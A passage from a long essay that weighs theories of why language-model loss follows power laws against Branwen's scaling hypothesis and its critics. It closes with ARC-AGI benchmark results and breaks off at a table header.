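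This result is a serious problem for the claim that predicting well means understanding the reality behind the data. Newton's laws produced every position in the training set, and the network predicted those positions almost perfectly without learning the laws in a form it could use elsewhere. An ideal compressor might well have found the laws, since a program that simulates gravity takes only a few lines, but training a Transformer was a poor substitute for searching for the shortest program.

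The result counts less against Branwen's version. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse and Kepler's method worked on all of them. A "lazy" network could predict the orbits without learning anything deeper. Branwen makes a similar point in an appendix to his essay about a different deep method, which treats a physical system as if it were minimising some quantity. He writes that a network that models only Pluto's orbit would be unlikely to learn this method, because such methods have to "pay their way". He leaves open whether a few thousand other solar systems would be enough. Ten million were not enough for the network in the study to learn Newton's law, but they were all examples of the same easy problem, and the network was about 1,600 times smaller than GPT-3.

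Part of the test was also unfair. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so neither a network nor a physicist could have worked out the mass from the positions. This can't explain all of the failure, because the predictions were still poor in the experiment on our own solar system, where Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the masses dropped out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which can be worked out from the bodies' motion, and the law they recovered was again nonsense.

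### What the better predictor learned

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in how the data had been presented. Vafa and colleagues had turned positions into tokens by cutting each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The network starts with random numbers for each bin, so it has to learn that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the published model and found that it had only partly learned how the bins were arranged. Their best linear fit from its internal map to the true coordinates explained 86 percent of the variation in those coordinates, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, it is very hard for a network to learn a law that depends on them.

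More data reduces this fault. In a simpler task with a single oscillating coordinate, the unexplained share of the map fell as the 1.15 power of the number of training tokens and rose as the 1.33 power of the number of bins, so doubling the bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for the same result. At 7,000 bins, the improvement slowed as the data grew. Giving each token more than about eight numbers made little difference. Scaling up could therefore have reduced the fault somewhat, but using fewer bins reduced it much faster.

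Liu and colleagues then replaced the tokens with plain coordinates and added noise during training so that the network would learn to recover from its own errors. With well-chosen noise, it predicted orbits better than the token version at every amount of data they tried. But when it was given the last 100 positions, it still didn't learn Newton's law. A probe scored 0.998 (where 1 is perfect) at reading the dimensions of the ellipse from the network, but only about 0.9 for the forces. When the network was given just the last two positions, the probe scored 0.999 for the forces and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions give the planet's velocity, which is enough to predict its next position with Newton's law, but they are too few to determine an ellipse.

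The network that received 100 positions predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, but it had the shallower account of the planets. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for understanding, and that designers have to constrain networks to favor simple local mechanisms. This is closer to the view Branwen attributed to DeepMind than to his own, although limiting how many past positions a network receives is a very small design constraint.

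Liu and colleagues' success with Newton's law was also limited. Every sun in their data had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In Vafa and colleagues' data the suns differed in mass, and two positions would not have been enough to tell a heavy sun from a light one. A probe is also a more lenient test, because it shows that the forces can be read from the network but not that the network could use them on a new task. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would perform better in situations unlike its training data.

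A defender of the scaling hypothesis can reply that the hypothesis is about varied data, which neither group used. If the training set had included moons, thrown stones and comets deflected by Jupiter, fitting ellipses would have failed constantly, and one law would have been simpler than a separate trick for each case. Language models are trained on text that is varied in this way and includes physics textbooks.

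Variety doesn't always seem to be enough. Vafa and colleagues cite Nikankin and colleagues (2024), who found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of partial rules, rather than a single coherent procedure. Arithmetic was Branwen's own example of a skill for which shallow solutions should eventually stop working. A large enough collection of partial rules can still get most sums right, so the finding is consistent with his prediction that models would learn arithmetic, but fits less well with his account of how they would learn it. Sutskever also became more doubtful about how well models apply what they learn from data to new situations. In a November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever* (Patel, 2025), he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem.

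## The view that scaling laws come from the structure of data

The pretraining thesis suggests why better prediction might bring understanding, but it doesn't explain why loss falls as a power law or why the exponent is so small. Several mathematical theories explain both by treating a network as a way of fitting a function. They derive the exponent from how the data varies or from how the network stores what it has learned. These theories don't involve understanding, so if one of them is right, the loss would follow the same curve whether or not the network understood anything.

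### Dividing the data into cells

Suppose the correct output of a model depends smoothly on d numbers, each between 0 and 1. A crude model could divide the space of inputs into cubes with sides of length s and give one fixed answer for each cube. It would need one parameter per cube, or N = s^−d parameters in total. Within a cube, the correct output differs from the fixed answer by an amount roughly proportional to s, so the squared error is roughly proportional to s². Since s = N^(−1/d), the squared error falls as N^(−2/d).

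A better model would fit a sloping plane in each cube. It would then miss only the curvature, which is proportional to s², and squaring that gives s⁴. The loss now falls twice as steeply on logarithmic axes:

L ∝ N^(−4/d)

Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* that neural networks do much the same thing. (Jared Kaplan was also the first author of OpenAI's scaling study.) Many networks consist of units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, so the network computes a function made of flat pieces. The exponent is the same for cross-entropy because, when the error in the predicted probabilities is small, the loss above the floor grows as the square of that error.

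Real data may have few enough dimensions for this to work, even though it seems to have far too many. A photograph contains millions of numbers, but pictures of one face turning under a lamp may differ only in the angle of the head and the brightness of the light. The pictures then lie on a two-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. Sharma and Kaplan assumed that a trained network finds such a manifold and keeps only the dimensions that matter for its task. The d in the formula is the number of those dimensions, which they call the intrinsic dimension.

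The theory also explains why the straight line continues for so long. OpenAI's exponent of 0.076 for parameters implies a d of about 53. At that dimension, halving the sides of the cells takes about nine quadrillion (2⁵³) times as many parameters. Even a millionfold increase shortens the sides by only 23 percent, so the network is doing nearly the same job at both sizes and there is no reason to expect the trend in its loss to change. If different network designs find roughly the same manifold, they should also have similar exponents, as transformers and LSTMs, an older design, do.

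To test the theory, Sharma and Kaplan gave one network, the teacher, random parameters and trained other networks, the students, to imitate it. They varied the number of inputs the teacher's output depended on from 2 to 19. To estimate d, they took the patterns of activity in the students' last hidden layer and compared each pattern's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These two distances become more alike as the dimension rises. Across these experiments, 4/α was close to the measured dimension. In one variant, they added the outputs of two teachers, one with three inputs and one with six. The measured dimension was about the sum of the two, but the exponent matched that of the six-input teacher alone. The theory had predicted this, because a student can learn the two parts separately and the harder part then determines the exponent.

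The theory did less well with language. In a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, the measured dimension was at least 90, well above the 53 implied by the observed exponent of 0.076. Sharma and Kaplan treat 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent, because a network can learn a function with a simple structure faster than the general argument allows. A dimension of 90 sets that limit at 0.044, which is consistent with 0.076 but also with any other exponent above 0.044. The method for estimating dimension is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions. When all the tokens came from one continuous passage, the estimate dropped to about 7, which suggests that text may not have a single dimension.

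The later formula with an irreducible loss makes the mismatch worse. The theory describes how the loss approaches the entropy of the text, so it predicts the exponent for the reducible loss, but OpenAI had fitted the total loss. DeepMind's exponent for the part of the reducible loss due to model size is about 0.34, which implies a dimension of about 12, far below the 90 or more that Sharma and Kaplan measured across separate texts.

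### Limited resolution and sampling noise

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer, Kaplan, Lee and Sharma, 2021) extended the argument from parameters to data. If D training examples are spread over a manifold of d dimensions, the distance from a new example to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d). A network that fits the training examples and varies smoothly between them makes errors that grow with this distance, so its loss should fall as about D^(−4/d). The paper calls this the resolution-limited regime, because more parameters and more data both help by letting the network resolve finer detail.

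A small network with plentiful data, by contrast, has no room for finer detail, so more examples only average out the quirks of its training sample. The variance of an average over D examples falls as 1/D, so the loss approaches its limit with an exponent of 1, whatever the subject or network design. For similar reasons, the loss of a very wide network trained on a small, fixed data set approaches its limit as one over the width. Bahri and colleagues call both cases the variance-limited regime. They tested the first prediction on networks with about a thousand parameters and the second on training sets of about a hundred examples, and found exponents close to 1 for a range of data sets and designs.

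This is the paper's most successful prediction, but it concerns conditions that developers of large models try to avoid. Bahri and colleagues say that real networks are closer to the resolution-limited regime, where the evidence is more mixed. They found that student networks trained to imitate a random teacher network followed the 4/d rule closely, but they describe the relationship as "less clear" for image networks on standard data sets.

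Bahri and colleagues did find good evidence that the inputs matter more than the task. They took a collection of images in 100 classes, merged the classes into broader categories and trained networks to sort the images into those. This changed the accuracy but not the exponent. Adding random noise to the images in a similar collection changed the exponent considerably. They suggest that networks mostly learn the structure of their inputs rather than anything specific to the task, which might explain why what they learn is useful for other tasks. Sutskever meant his compression argument to explain the same thing.

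### Learning the strongest patterns first

Another way to derive the power law starts from how much the data varies in each direction. Photographs in a collection may vary most in overall brightness, and next most in how much brighter the top is than the bottom. Statisticians can find all such directions and rank them by how much the data varies along each. They call these amounts of variation eigenvalues and the ranked list a spectrum.

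Suppose the strength of the i-th direction is proportional to i^−(1+α), and a model learns the strongest directions first. After it has learned n directions, its remaining error is the sum of the strengths of the directions it hasn't learned, which is roughly proportional to n^−α. If α is 1, the strengths are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to 1.64. The remaining error is 0.095 after ten directions and 0.010 after a hundred. Each tenfold increase in the number of directions cuts the error to about a tenth, because the strengths follow a power law.

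Bahri and colleagues showed that this account agrees with the manifold theory in simple models. On a d-dimensional manifold, smoothness limits how slowly the strengths can decline. A typical spectrum at that limit gives an exponent proportional to 1/d, so the two accounts then describe the same structure in different ways.

*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) examined the spectra of small colour images, each described by 3,072 numbers, and of tokens from Wikipedia articles, each described by the 768 numbers that GPT-2 assigns to it. From about the tenth direction onwards, both spectra followed an approximate power law over a few orders of magnitude. No gap separated a few important directions from noise, so a model could always gain a little more by including more directions.

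The spectrum has only 3,072 directions, however, so a large enough model would have no more of them to learn. Maloney and colleagues found that a network creates new ones. When they passed the images through a layer of random weighted sums, the power law did not extend, because a weighted sum of old directions adds nothing new. When they then set the negative results to zero, as the units of many networks do, the power law extended further as they added units, up to a limit set by the number of images.

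They then built a model simple enough to solve with mathematics. Each data point consists of M hidden numbers whose strengths follow a power law, and the correct answer is a random weighted sum of all of them. The model sees only N random mixtures of the hidden numbers, and it finds the best way to combine them from T training examples. As long as M is much larger than N and T, simulations of the model fit a simple formula:

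L = L₀(1/N + 1/T)^α

If α = 1 and there are a thousand features and a thousand examples, the bracket equals 0.002. Ten times as many features reduces it to 0.0011, and adding more features can never bring it below 0.001. Ten times as many of both reduces it to 0.0002. OpenAI found the same pattern in language models, where loss falls as a power law in one quantity until a shortage of the other makes it level off. Under this model, it is also better to increase features and examples in equal proportion, as the Chinchilla study found for parameters and tokens.

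The data in this model is random apart from its spectrum, so there is nothing in it to understand. The features are random mixtures that never change during training. Maloney and colleagues conclude that "probably feature learning isn't an essential part of scaling laws". In that respect their model is very different from Branwen's account, since he thought that training gradually replaces shallow features with deeper ones. They also use "scaling hypothesis" to mean a scaling law, as some other authors do.

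Maloney and colleagues' model predicts that if N or T grows larger than M, the spectrum runs out of directions and the loss levels off permanently. They wrote that nobody had seen this in experiments with language models, and that it would be very interesting to know how large M is for natural text or images. Their model does not cover compute, because it assumes that training has reached the best possible solution.

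They summarise the result as "power-law in, power-law out", and conjecture that better network designs are better at preserving the data's power law. In their own test, the layer of random units made the spectrum slightly less steep, which would make the loss fall more slowly. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) proved in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* that one family of random layers preserves the exponent, apart from a logarithmic correction. Their proof assumes random weights and data that follows a bell curve. Neither assumption holds for a trained Transformer, so the conjecture about better designs is still open.

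### Width and depth

In these theories the exponent comes from the data, but more recent work traces part of it to the network. Between layers, a Transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of this list, m, is the network's width. Text has far more than m features worth representing, such as being a surname or belonging to a legal document. The network can represent them all by giving each one a direction in the space of m numbers and letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Because of this overlap, activating one feature slightly activates the others, an effect called interference.

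Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the network's width halves the interference between them. If interference limits the network, its loss should fall in inverse proportion to its width.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) tested this in a toy model with 10,240 features. With strong superposition, the loss followed a power law in the width with an exponent close to 1, though the exponent changes if some features are far more common than others. The paper notes that earlier theories of scaling had implicitly assumed weak superposition, where the exponent depends sensitively on how the data is distributed. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the paper also compared the toy model's prediction with language models whose parameters are public and found a width exponent of 0.91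 ± 0.04. The survey concludes that this supports one interpretation of the final layer, which turns the internal numbers into token probabilities, but doesn't explain how the loss scales throughout the network. A more direct test would be to change the amount of interference and see whether the loss changes as predicted.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, compared three ways a model might use its depth. Layers might build on one another, with early ones handling grammar and later ones meaning and reasoning. They might follow a smooth path in small steps, with more layers tracing it more exactly. Or they might all make similar estimates with different errors, which partly cancel when the estimates are added together.

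The researchers measured how much each layer of a language model changed its representation of a token. In a model with 410 million parameters, the first and last layers made large changes, while the middle layers made small and fairly even ones for 99.6 percent of tokens. The rest stopped changing early, and those the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. In deeper models, each middle layer made proportionally smaller changes. These results don't fit the idea that layers build on one another, which predicts that easy tokens finish early and deeper models add new stages at the end. Successive changes were also only weakly related, which doesn't fit a smooth path. The remaining explanation is that the model averages estimates from its layers, since the squared error of an average of ℓ independent estimates falls as 1/ℓ. Experiments with toy networks supported this explanation,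 although smooth paths could also produce an exponent near 1 if training stopped early.

Liu and colleagues then split the size term of DeepMind's formula into one term for width and one for depth, and fitted it to about 200 points recovered from the Chinchilla paper. The exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth. The number of parameters, N, is roughly proportional to m²ℓ, where m is width and ℓ is depth. If width and depth grow in proportion and both exponents are 1, the loss due to limited size falls as N^(−1/3), which is close to DeepMind's exponent of 0.34. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures come from the same training runs.

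If this account of depth is correct, much of the gain from a larger network's extra layers comes from more accurate averaging, and little from deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues call this use of depth inefficient and suggest that new designs could do better. However, their measurements are averages over all tokens, and on Branwen's account reasoning matters for only a few of them. If those few tokens did need many layers of inference, they would barely affect the average.

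### A long list of skills

Another theory divides what a model learns into separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. Some quanta, such as putting a space after a comma, are needed constantly, while others are hardly ever needed. The theory assumes that the k-th most common quantum is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(a+1), and that networks learn quanta in order from most to least common.

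Suppose each token requires one skill, and having that skill always reduces the loss by the same amount. After the network has learned n skills, the reducible loss is then the combined frequency of the skills it still lacks, which is roughly proportional to n^−a. With a = 0.35, close to DeepMind's exponent for parameters, the most common skill is needed for 29 percent of tokens, the tenth for 1.3 percent and the thousandth for about one token in 39,000.

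| Skills learned | Reducible loss remaining |
|---|---|
| 10 | 36% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 10,000 | 3.3% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of skills learned, n, cuts the reducible loss to 45 percent of its previous value. If every skill takes up about the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the loss falls as N^−a. The sum is the same as for the spectrum, but each term now represents a skill that the network either has or lacks.

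The theory also explains how a smooth curve can come from sudden steps. Some abilities appear abruptly in training, such as that of the induction head, a small circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a skill at rank 1,000 lowers the loss by one nat each time it is needed, learning it lowers the average loss by only 0.000026 nats. Thousands of such steps, spread over training, would look like a smooth curve.

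Some direct evidence for quanta comes from an automated search through a language model's predictions, which picked out groups of tokens that seem to need one skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. But it isn't clear what should count as one skill. If models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, arithmetic could be one quantum, a hundred, or none. Many skills also depend on others, as long division depends on subtraction, so networks can't always learn them in order of frequency. Nobody has counted the skills in a corpus independently of the loss curve, so in practice researchers choose the value of *a* to fit the exponent they want to explain.

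### Predictions made in advance

The quanta theory does make one prediction that can't be adjusted in this way, which is that the exponent for data should be smaller than the exponent for parameters, by an amount the theory fixes. The manifold and spectral theories predict that the two should be equal. In the quanta theory, a network has to encounter a skill a certain number of times to learn it. The rarest skill it can learn from D tokens is the one for which D × n^−(a+1) just reaches that number, so n grows as D^(1/(1+a)), and the loss falls as D^(−a/(1+a)). When a is 0.35, ten times the data gives only 5.5 times as many skills.

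| Source of the exponents | Parameters, measured | Data, measured | Data, if the exponents are equal | Data, if skills are learned by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.076 | 0.071 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues' refit | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.348 | 0.258 |

The measured data exponent is above the quanta prediction in every row. The two are close only in DeepMind's published fit, which contained the error that Besiroglu and colleagues found. The prediction of equal exponents is closer in the other two rows, though not exact. Sharma and Kaplan noticed in 2020 that data exponents were slightly larger than parameter exponents in almost all the studies they knew, which neither prediction explains. The data exponent depends so much on the fitting method that the test isn't decisive. Liu and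 colleagues got 0.30 from largely the same recovered points that Besiroglu and colleagues used to get 0.366.

The argument for the variance-limited regime predicts exponents of 1 without any measurement of the data, and experiments confirmed them. The exponent of 1 for width likewise follows from geometry and is close to the 0.91 and 0.98 found in language models, but it assumes strong superposition. The 4/d rule needs an independent measurement of the dimension. With that measurement, the rule works for random teachers but gives only a loose lower limit for language. The spectral theory predicts the exponent correctly when researchers build the data themselves. Doing the same for GPT-3 or Chinchilla would require the spectrum of the features that the trained network uses, and Maloney and colleagues leave the connection between better networks and their spectra to future work. For large language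 models, most of these theories explain why a power law is reasonable to expect, but developers still have to measure the exponent.

### Data, design and engineering

If the manifold and spectral theories are right, scaling laws probably depend more on the data than on the network's design. On this view, text and images contain detail at every level, somewhat like a fractal. Any network that is flexible enough learns the coarse patterns first and then finer and rarer ones, and a larger network or a longer training run learns more of them. The design affects how efficiently the network learns, but the data is the reason that the improvement roughly follows a power law. This view fits Hestness and colleagues' finding that different designs had similar exponents, and Bahri and colleagues' finding that noise in the inputs changed the exponent.

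The work on width and depth counts against a strong version of this view. If interference between features sets the width exponent, that exponent would be nearly the same for many kinds of data. Liu and colleagues suggest that the depth exponent may come partly from the design of Transformers, in which each layer adds a correction to a running total. The view also relies on the spectra of natural data following power laws, and nobody has a settled explanation of why they do.

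Even with the right data, a smooth curve isn't guaranteed. It depends on at least five conditions:

- The objective has to go on rewarding finer detail. Next-token prediction does, because any pattern that affects the text can lower the loss. A network that only sorts pictures into cats and dogs can run out of things to learn.
- The data has to contain patterns of every degree of rarity, and the rare ones must recur often enough, in different forms, for a network to learn them.
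- The architecture must be able to represent those patterns, and the signals passing through it must neither blow up nor fade away as it grows.
- The optimiser has to keep making progress at large sizes. Plain gradient descent, the simplest method, often fails at this, and even better methods need a carefully chosen learning-rate schedule.
- The infrastructure has to keep thousands of processors working together and catch numerical faults before they ruin a run.

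If any of these fails, the loss levels off early or training breaks down. This helps explain why researchers didn't discover scaling laws much sooner, even though making a network larger is easy to try. In many early experiments, something other than size was probably limiting the network's performance. A bend in a loss curve doesn't by itself show that the data has run out of structure, since a badly chosen learning rate can also cause one.

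### Where reasoning would come in

None of this contradicts Branwen. A theory can rank patterns by strength or frequency without identifying them, and some of the rare ones may be those he had in mind, such as keeping track of who is alive in a story. His claim that the last bits are the deepest would then mean that the skills people associate with intelligence rank low in strength or frequency. This claim can't be expressed in the manifold and spectral theories, because cells and directions of variation don't correspond to abilities a person would recognise.

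The quanta theory comes closest to connecting scaling laws with the scaling hypothesis. It describes both loss and abilities with one ordered list of skills, so a falling loss means that the network is acquiring more of them. But the order depends on how often each skill is useful in the corpus, which has little to do with how difficult people find it. A network trained on ordinary web pages will learn the habits of internet forums and a great deal of celebrity news before any advanced mathematics, because they come up more often. If developers add more mathematics to the corpus, mathematical skills move up the list, and a much smaller network can learn them. Two networks trained on different corpora could therefore learn the same number of skills and be able to do very different things.

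The theory also doesn't distinguish a skill from a fact such as a surname. To argue that a falling loss will lead to reasoning, a supporter of the scaling hypothesis would have to show that the list contains general methods as well as facts and narrow tricks, and that networks learn those methods at a size somebody can afford to train.

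## The view that the hypothesis is untestable or false

Some critics of the scaling hypothesis say that no result could refute it, and others say that existing results already have. The same claim can't be both untestable and refuted, so whether each critic is right depends largely on which version of the hypothesis they mean.

### A forecast with no names or dates

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that the strong form of the hypothesis is untestable. They consider their weak hypothesis, that loss falls as a power of compute, easy to test, since it would be false if loss stopped falling. They also call it uninteresting. Scientists and philosophers pay attention to scaling laws because they expect lower loss to bring new abilities, and without that connection it would hardly matter whether the laws held.

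The claim about new abilities is the one they care about, and they have trouble pinning it down. By a common definition, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They object that this covers almost everything. Children start with single syllables and need years to reach grammatical conversation, so every human ability would count as emergent. They therefore add two conditions: the ability must appear sharply, and nobody can easily have predicted when. (Other researchers think the sharpness comes partly from how the tests are scored.)

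Anyone who accepts the condition of unpredictability can predict only that some larger model will have some new ability. No experiment can refute that prediction, because a larger model can always be built. Psychologists also speak of emergence, for example when they explain grammar by the joint action of many simple units, none of which contains a rule. But they start with abilities that people are known to have and ask what produces them, so they can test one explanation against another. Supporters of scaling start with the mechanism and don't specify which abilities it will produce.

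Branwen's version doesn't require surprise, so this argument doesn't apply to it directly, but its defenders could explain disappointing results in other ways. *The Scaling Hypothesis* makes the claim conditional on an architecture that scales, so if progress stopped, a defender could say that Transformers were not such an architecture, or that the data wasn't varied enough. Branwen also maintains that a model's output can show that it knows something but never that it doesn't. He thought GPT-3's arithmetic scores greatly understated its ability because of the way its text was split into tokens, and he noted that adding commas to the numbers markedly improved its five-digit sums. This explanation was reasonable because he could test it. If defenders may always blame the design, the data or the prompt without checking, no result could refute the hypothesis.

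### Tests made for people

Even if someone names an ability in advance, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin doubt that researchers could tell whether a model had it. Tests of human intelligence work because people who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on others, which gives psychologists a reason to infer a common factor, called *g*, behind the scores. Journalists have credited GPT-4 with an IQ of 150 and Anthropic's Claude 3 with 100. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite an analysis that found the models' performance lacked the correlations needed for the test to measure *g*, and they conclude that the models' scores are effectively meaningless.

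They make the same point about theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. Different tests of it agree with one another in humans and other great apes, which is to be expected because apes evolved by cooperating and competing with their own kind. Language models have no such history. A model that passes one of these tests may fail another, and nobody has a theory of which others it should pass. Arguing that a model must simulate people's minds to predict stories about them assumes the pretraining thesis, which Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the compression hypothesis and regard as unproven.

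They also find a gap in its mathematical support. Learning theory guarantees good results on new data only for simple models, with simplicity measured by VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of models can sort into two groups in every possible way. People often estimate this by counting parameters. Yet the family of curves sin(ωx) has only one parameter and an infinite VC dimension, because ω can be set to produce any pattern of positive and negative results on any number of well-chosen points. Counting parameters therefore doesn't show how simple a trained network is, and a network that is simple in this sense doesn't necessarily contain a simulation of the world.

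They do not deny that machines are intelligent, and they write that things were hot and cold before anyone invented the thermometer. Their objection is weaker when the test is the work people want done. If a model repairs a program, the program runs regardless of which faculty the model used. The objection applies again when someone infers from that repair that the model could also run a company.

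### Naming an ability in advance

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers develop a theory of which abilities to expect at which scale, and that they preregister their experiments by publishing the hypothesis and planned analysis before seeing any results. This advice suggests a reply to their charge that the scaling hypothesis is untestable. Supporters can make it testable by naming an ability and the scale at which they expect it, because researchers can then check whether a model of that size has the ability.

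In a note of December 2020, Branwen wrote that almost no researcher was willing to go on record about which abilities models of 1, 10 or 100 trillion parameters would have. He made one rough guess himself, based on looking at the graphs, that many benchmarks "would fall by 10t parameters". His example was WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The guess includes a test and a model size but no score, and GPT-3 could already do part of the test.

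OpenAI used much smaller models to forecast GPT-4's pass rate on part of a coding test. This came closer to what Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask for, since the forecast gave a task, a number and an amount of compute. But OpenAI could make it only for problems that the small models already sometimes solved, which means it predicted the growth of an existing ability. A comparable forecast for an ability that small models lack altogether is hard to find, so the charge still largely holds for such abilities.

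Branwen made the same demand of his critics, asking those who were certain that general intelligence was decades away "what specific task, what specific number" would change their minds. The question is fair, because the claim that language models will never really understand is as hard to refute as the claim that larger models will do something new.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

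In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, distinguished a system's skill at a task from its intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently it acquires skill at new tasks, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. By this definition, a developer can make a system more skilled by training it on more data without making it more intelligent. Two students may get the same mark in an exam even though one studied for a week and the other spent five years memorising every past paper. An exam in a new subject would distinguish them.

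On this definition, a scaling law could hold forever without any gain in intelligence. A model trained on more text has had more experience, so its scores rise on every test that resembles the text, but the curve doesn't measure how much help it would need with something unfamiliar. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports Chollet's view that falling computing costs drove most of the breakthroughs of the 2010s, and that the resulting race for larger models made it harder to tell memorised skill from general intelligence. Chollet (2025) wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

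This claim concerns only pretraining. It does not rule out systems that adapt to a new problem while working on it, which is the direction Chollet favours.

### LeCun on prediction and Marcus on rules

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who led AI research at Meta for years, thinks language models are the wrong kind of system. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026, in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, that he still sees no viable path from them to human-level intelligence. He does not object to learning by prediction. Branwen's essay uses his comparison of intelligence to a cake, in which learning from unlabelled data is the cake, learning from labelled examples is the frosting and learning from rewards is the cherry.

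LeCun objects to predicting text one token at a time. He argues that text records only a little of what people and animals learn by watching and handling things, and that a system that just continues a text has no separate way to compare plans by their consequences. He proposed an alternative design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), with modules for perception, for predicting the world and for judging outcomes. Its world model would predict an abstract summary of what comes next and leave out the unpredictable details.

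He has also argued that errors in generated text build up. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer irreparably off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is one in a thousand, 61 percent of 500-token answers stay on course, but fewer than 1 percent of 5,000-token answers do. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that the model can't recover from these errors. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes can stay on course through long answers, and larger or better-trained models may also have a much smaller e.

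Branwen's hypothesis isn't limited to text, so a large, uniform network that learned from video could satisfy both his and LeCun's demand for richer data. But LeCun wants to design modules, while Branwen expects a single network to develop whatever it needs.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well near their training examples and unreliably away from them. In one of his early experiments, a small network was trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, its copies still ended in 0. A person would have inferred the rule "copy every digit". The network had separate weights for each digit of its output, so nothing it learned about the other digits carried over to the last.

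In his 2022 article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus applied this to scaling. He called scaling laws mere observations that might not hold forever, like Moore's law, the trend in the density of computer chips. He also objected that they track a model's predictions and not its comprehension. He recommends hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. The evidence that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics fits his account well, as does the orbit-predicting network that failed to learn Newton's law. In September 2026, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* that he disputed the claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has artificial general intelligence (AGI).

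Marcus's case is harder to test than Chollet's because every system fails somewhere. A count of odd failures shows that a model is unreliable, but not whether the next model will fail less.

### A test designed to resist scale

Chollet applied his definition in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes each task as a set of usually two to six pairs of small coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. For example, coloured cells may fall as if under gravity, or everything but the largest shape may disappear. The system has to apply the rule to a new grid. Each task has a different rule, so memorising answers is of little use. Branwen himself suggested in 2020 that a test like this might capture what ordinary benchmarks had missed in GPT-3.

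The tasks are easy for people. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97 and 98 percent. For its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, two to ten people attempted each task, and the organisers kept only those that at least two untrained members of the public had solved. They report record scores only on tasks they have not made public, to reduce the risk that a model has seen the answers.

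The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs the tests, introduced ARC-AGI-2 by saying "Scale is not enough" and described the test as resistant to brute force. In May 2025 the best AI systems scored about 3 percent. By the end of the year, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at a cost of $2.20 per task. In July 2026 the best score passed 90 percent.

ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be harder still. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the test's standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

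These scores count actions as well as solutions, because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. For comparison, it had about 500 members of the public play the games and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Before the launch, it expected machines to keep needing more actions than people, even when they eventually found the solution. This expectation was wrong, because in a more favourable set-up Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

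This result counts heavily against a strong reading of the sceptics' case. On a test the sceptics had chosen, Astra, a network built for general use, learned unfamiliar games from less interaction than most people needed. However, Chollet's definition also takes account of what a system already knows, and Astra had been through an enormous amount of training before its first move, including far more reading than a person brings to the game. The result shows that Astra used new experience efficiently, but it does not account for that earlier training.

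### Why both sides claim the result

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people may one day look back on Astra as the arrival of AGI. Critics replied that Astra's headline score of 99.9 percent depended on OpenAI's own software. They meant the harness, the program that shows the model each state of the game and sends back its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. Its Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

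| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
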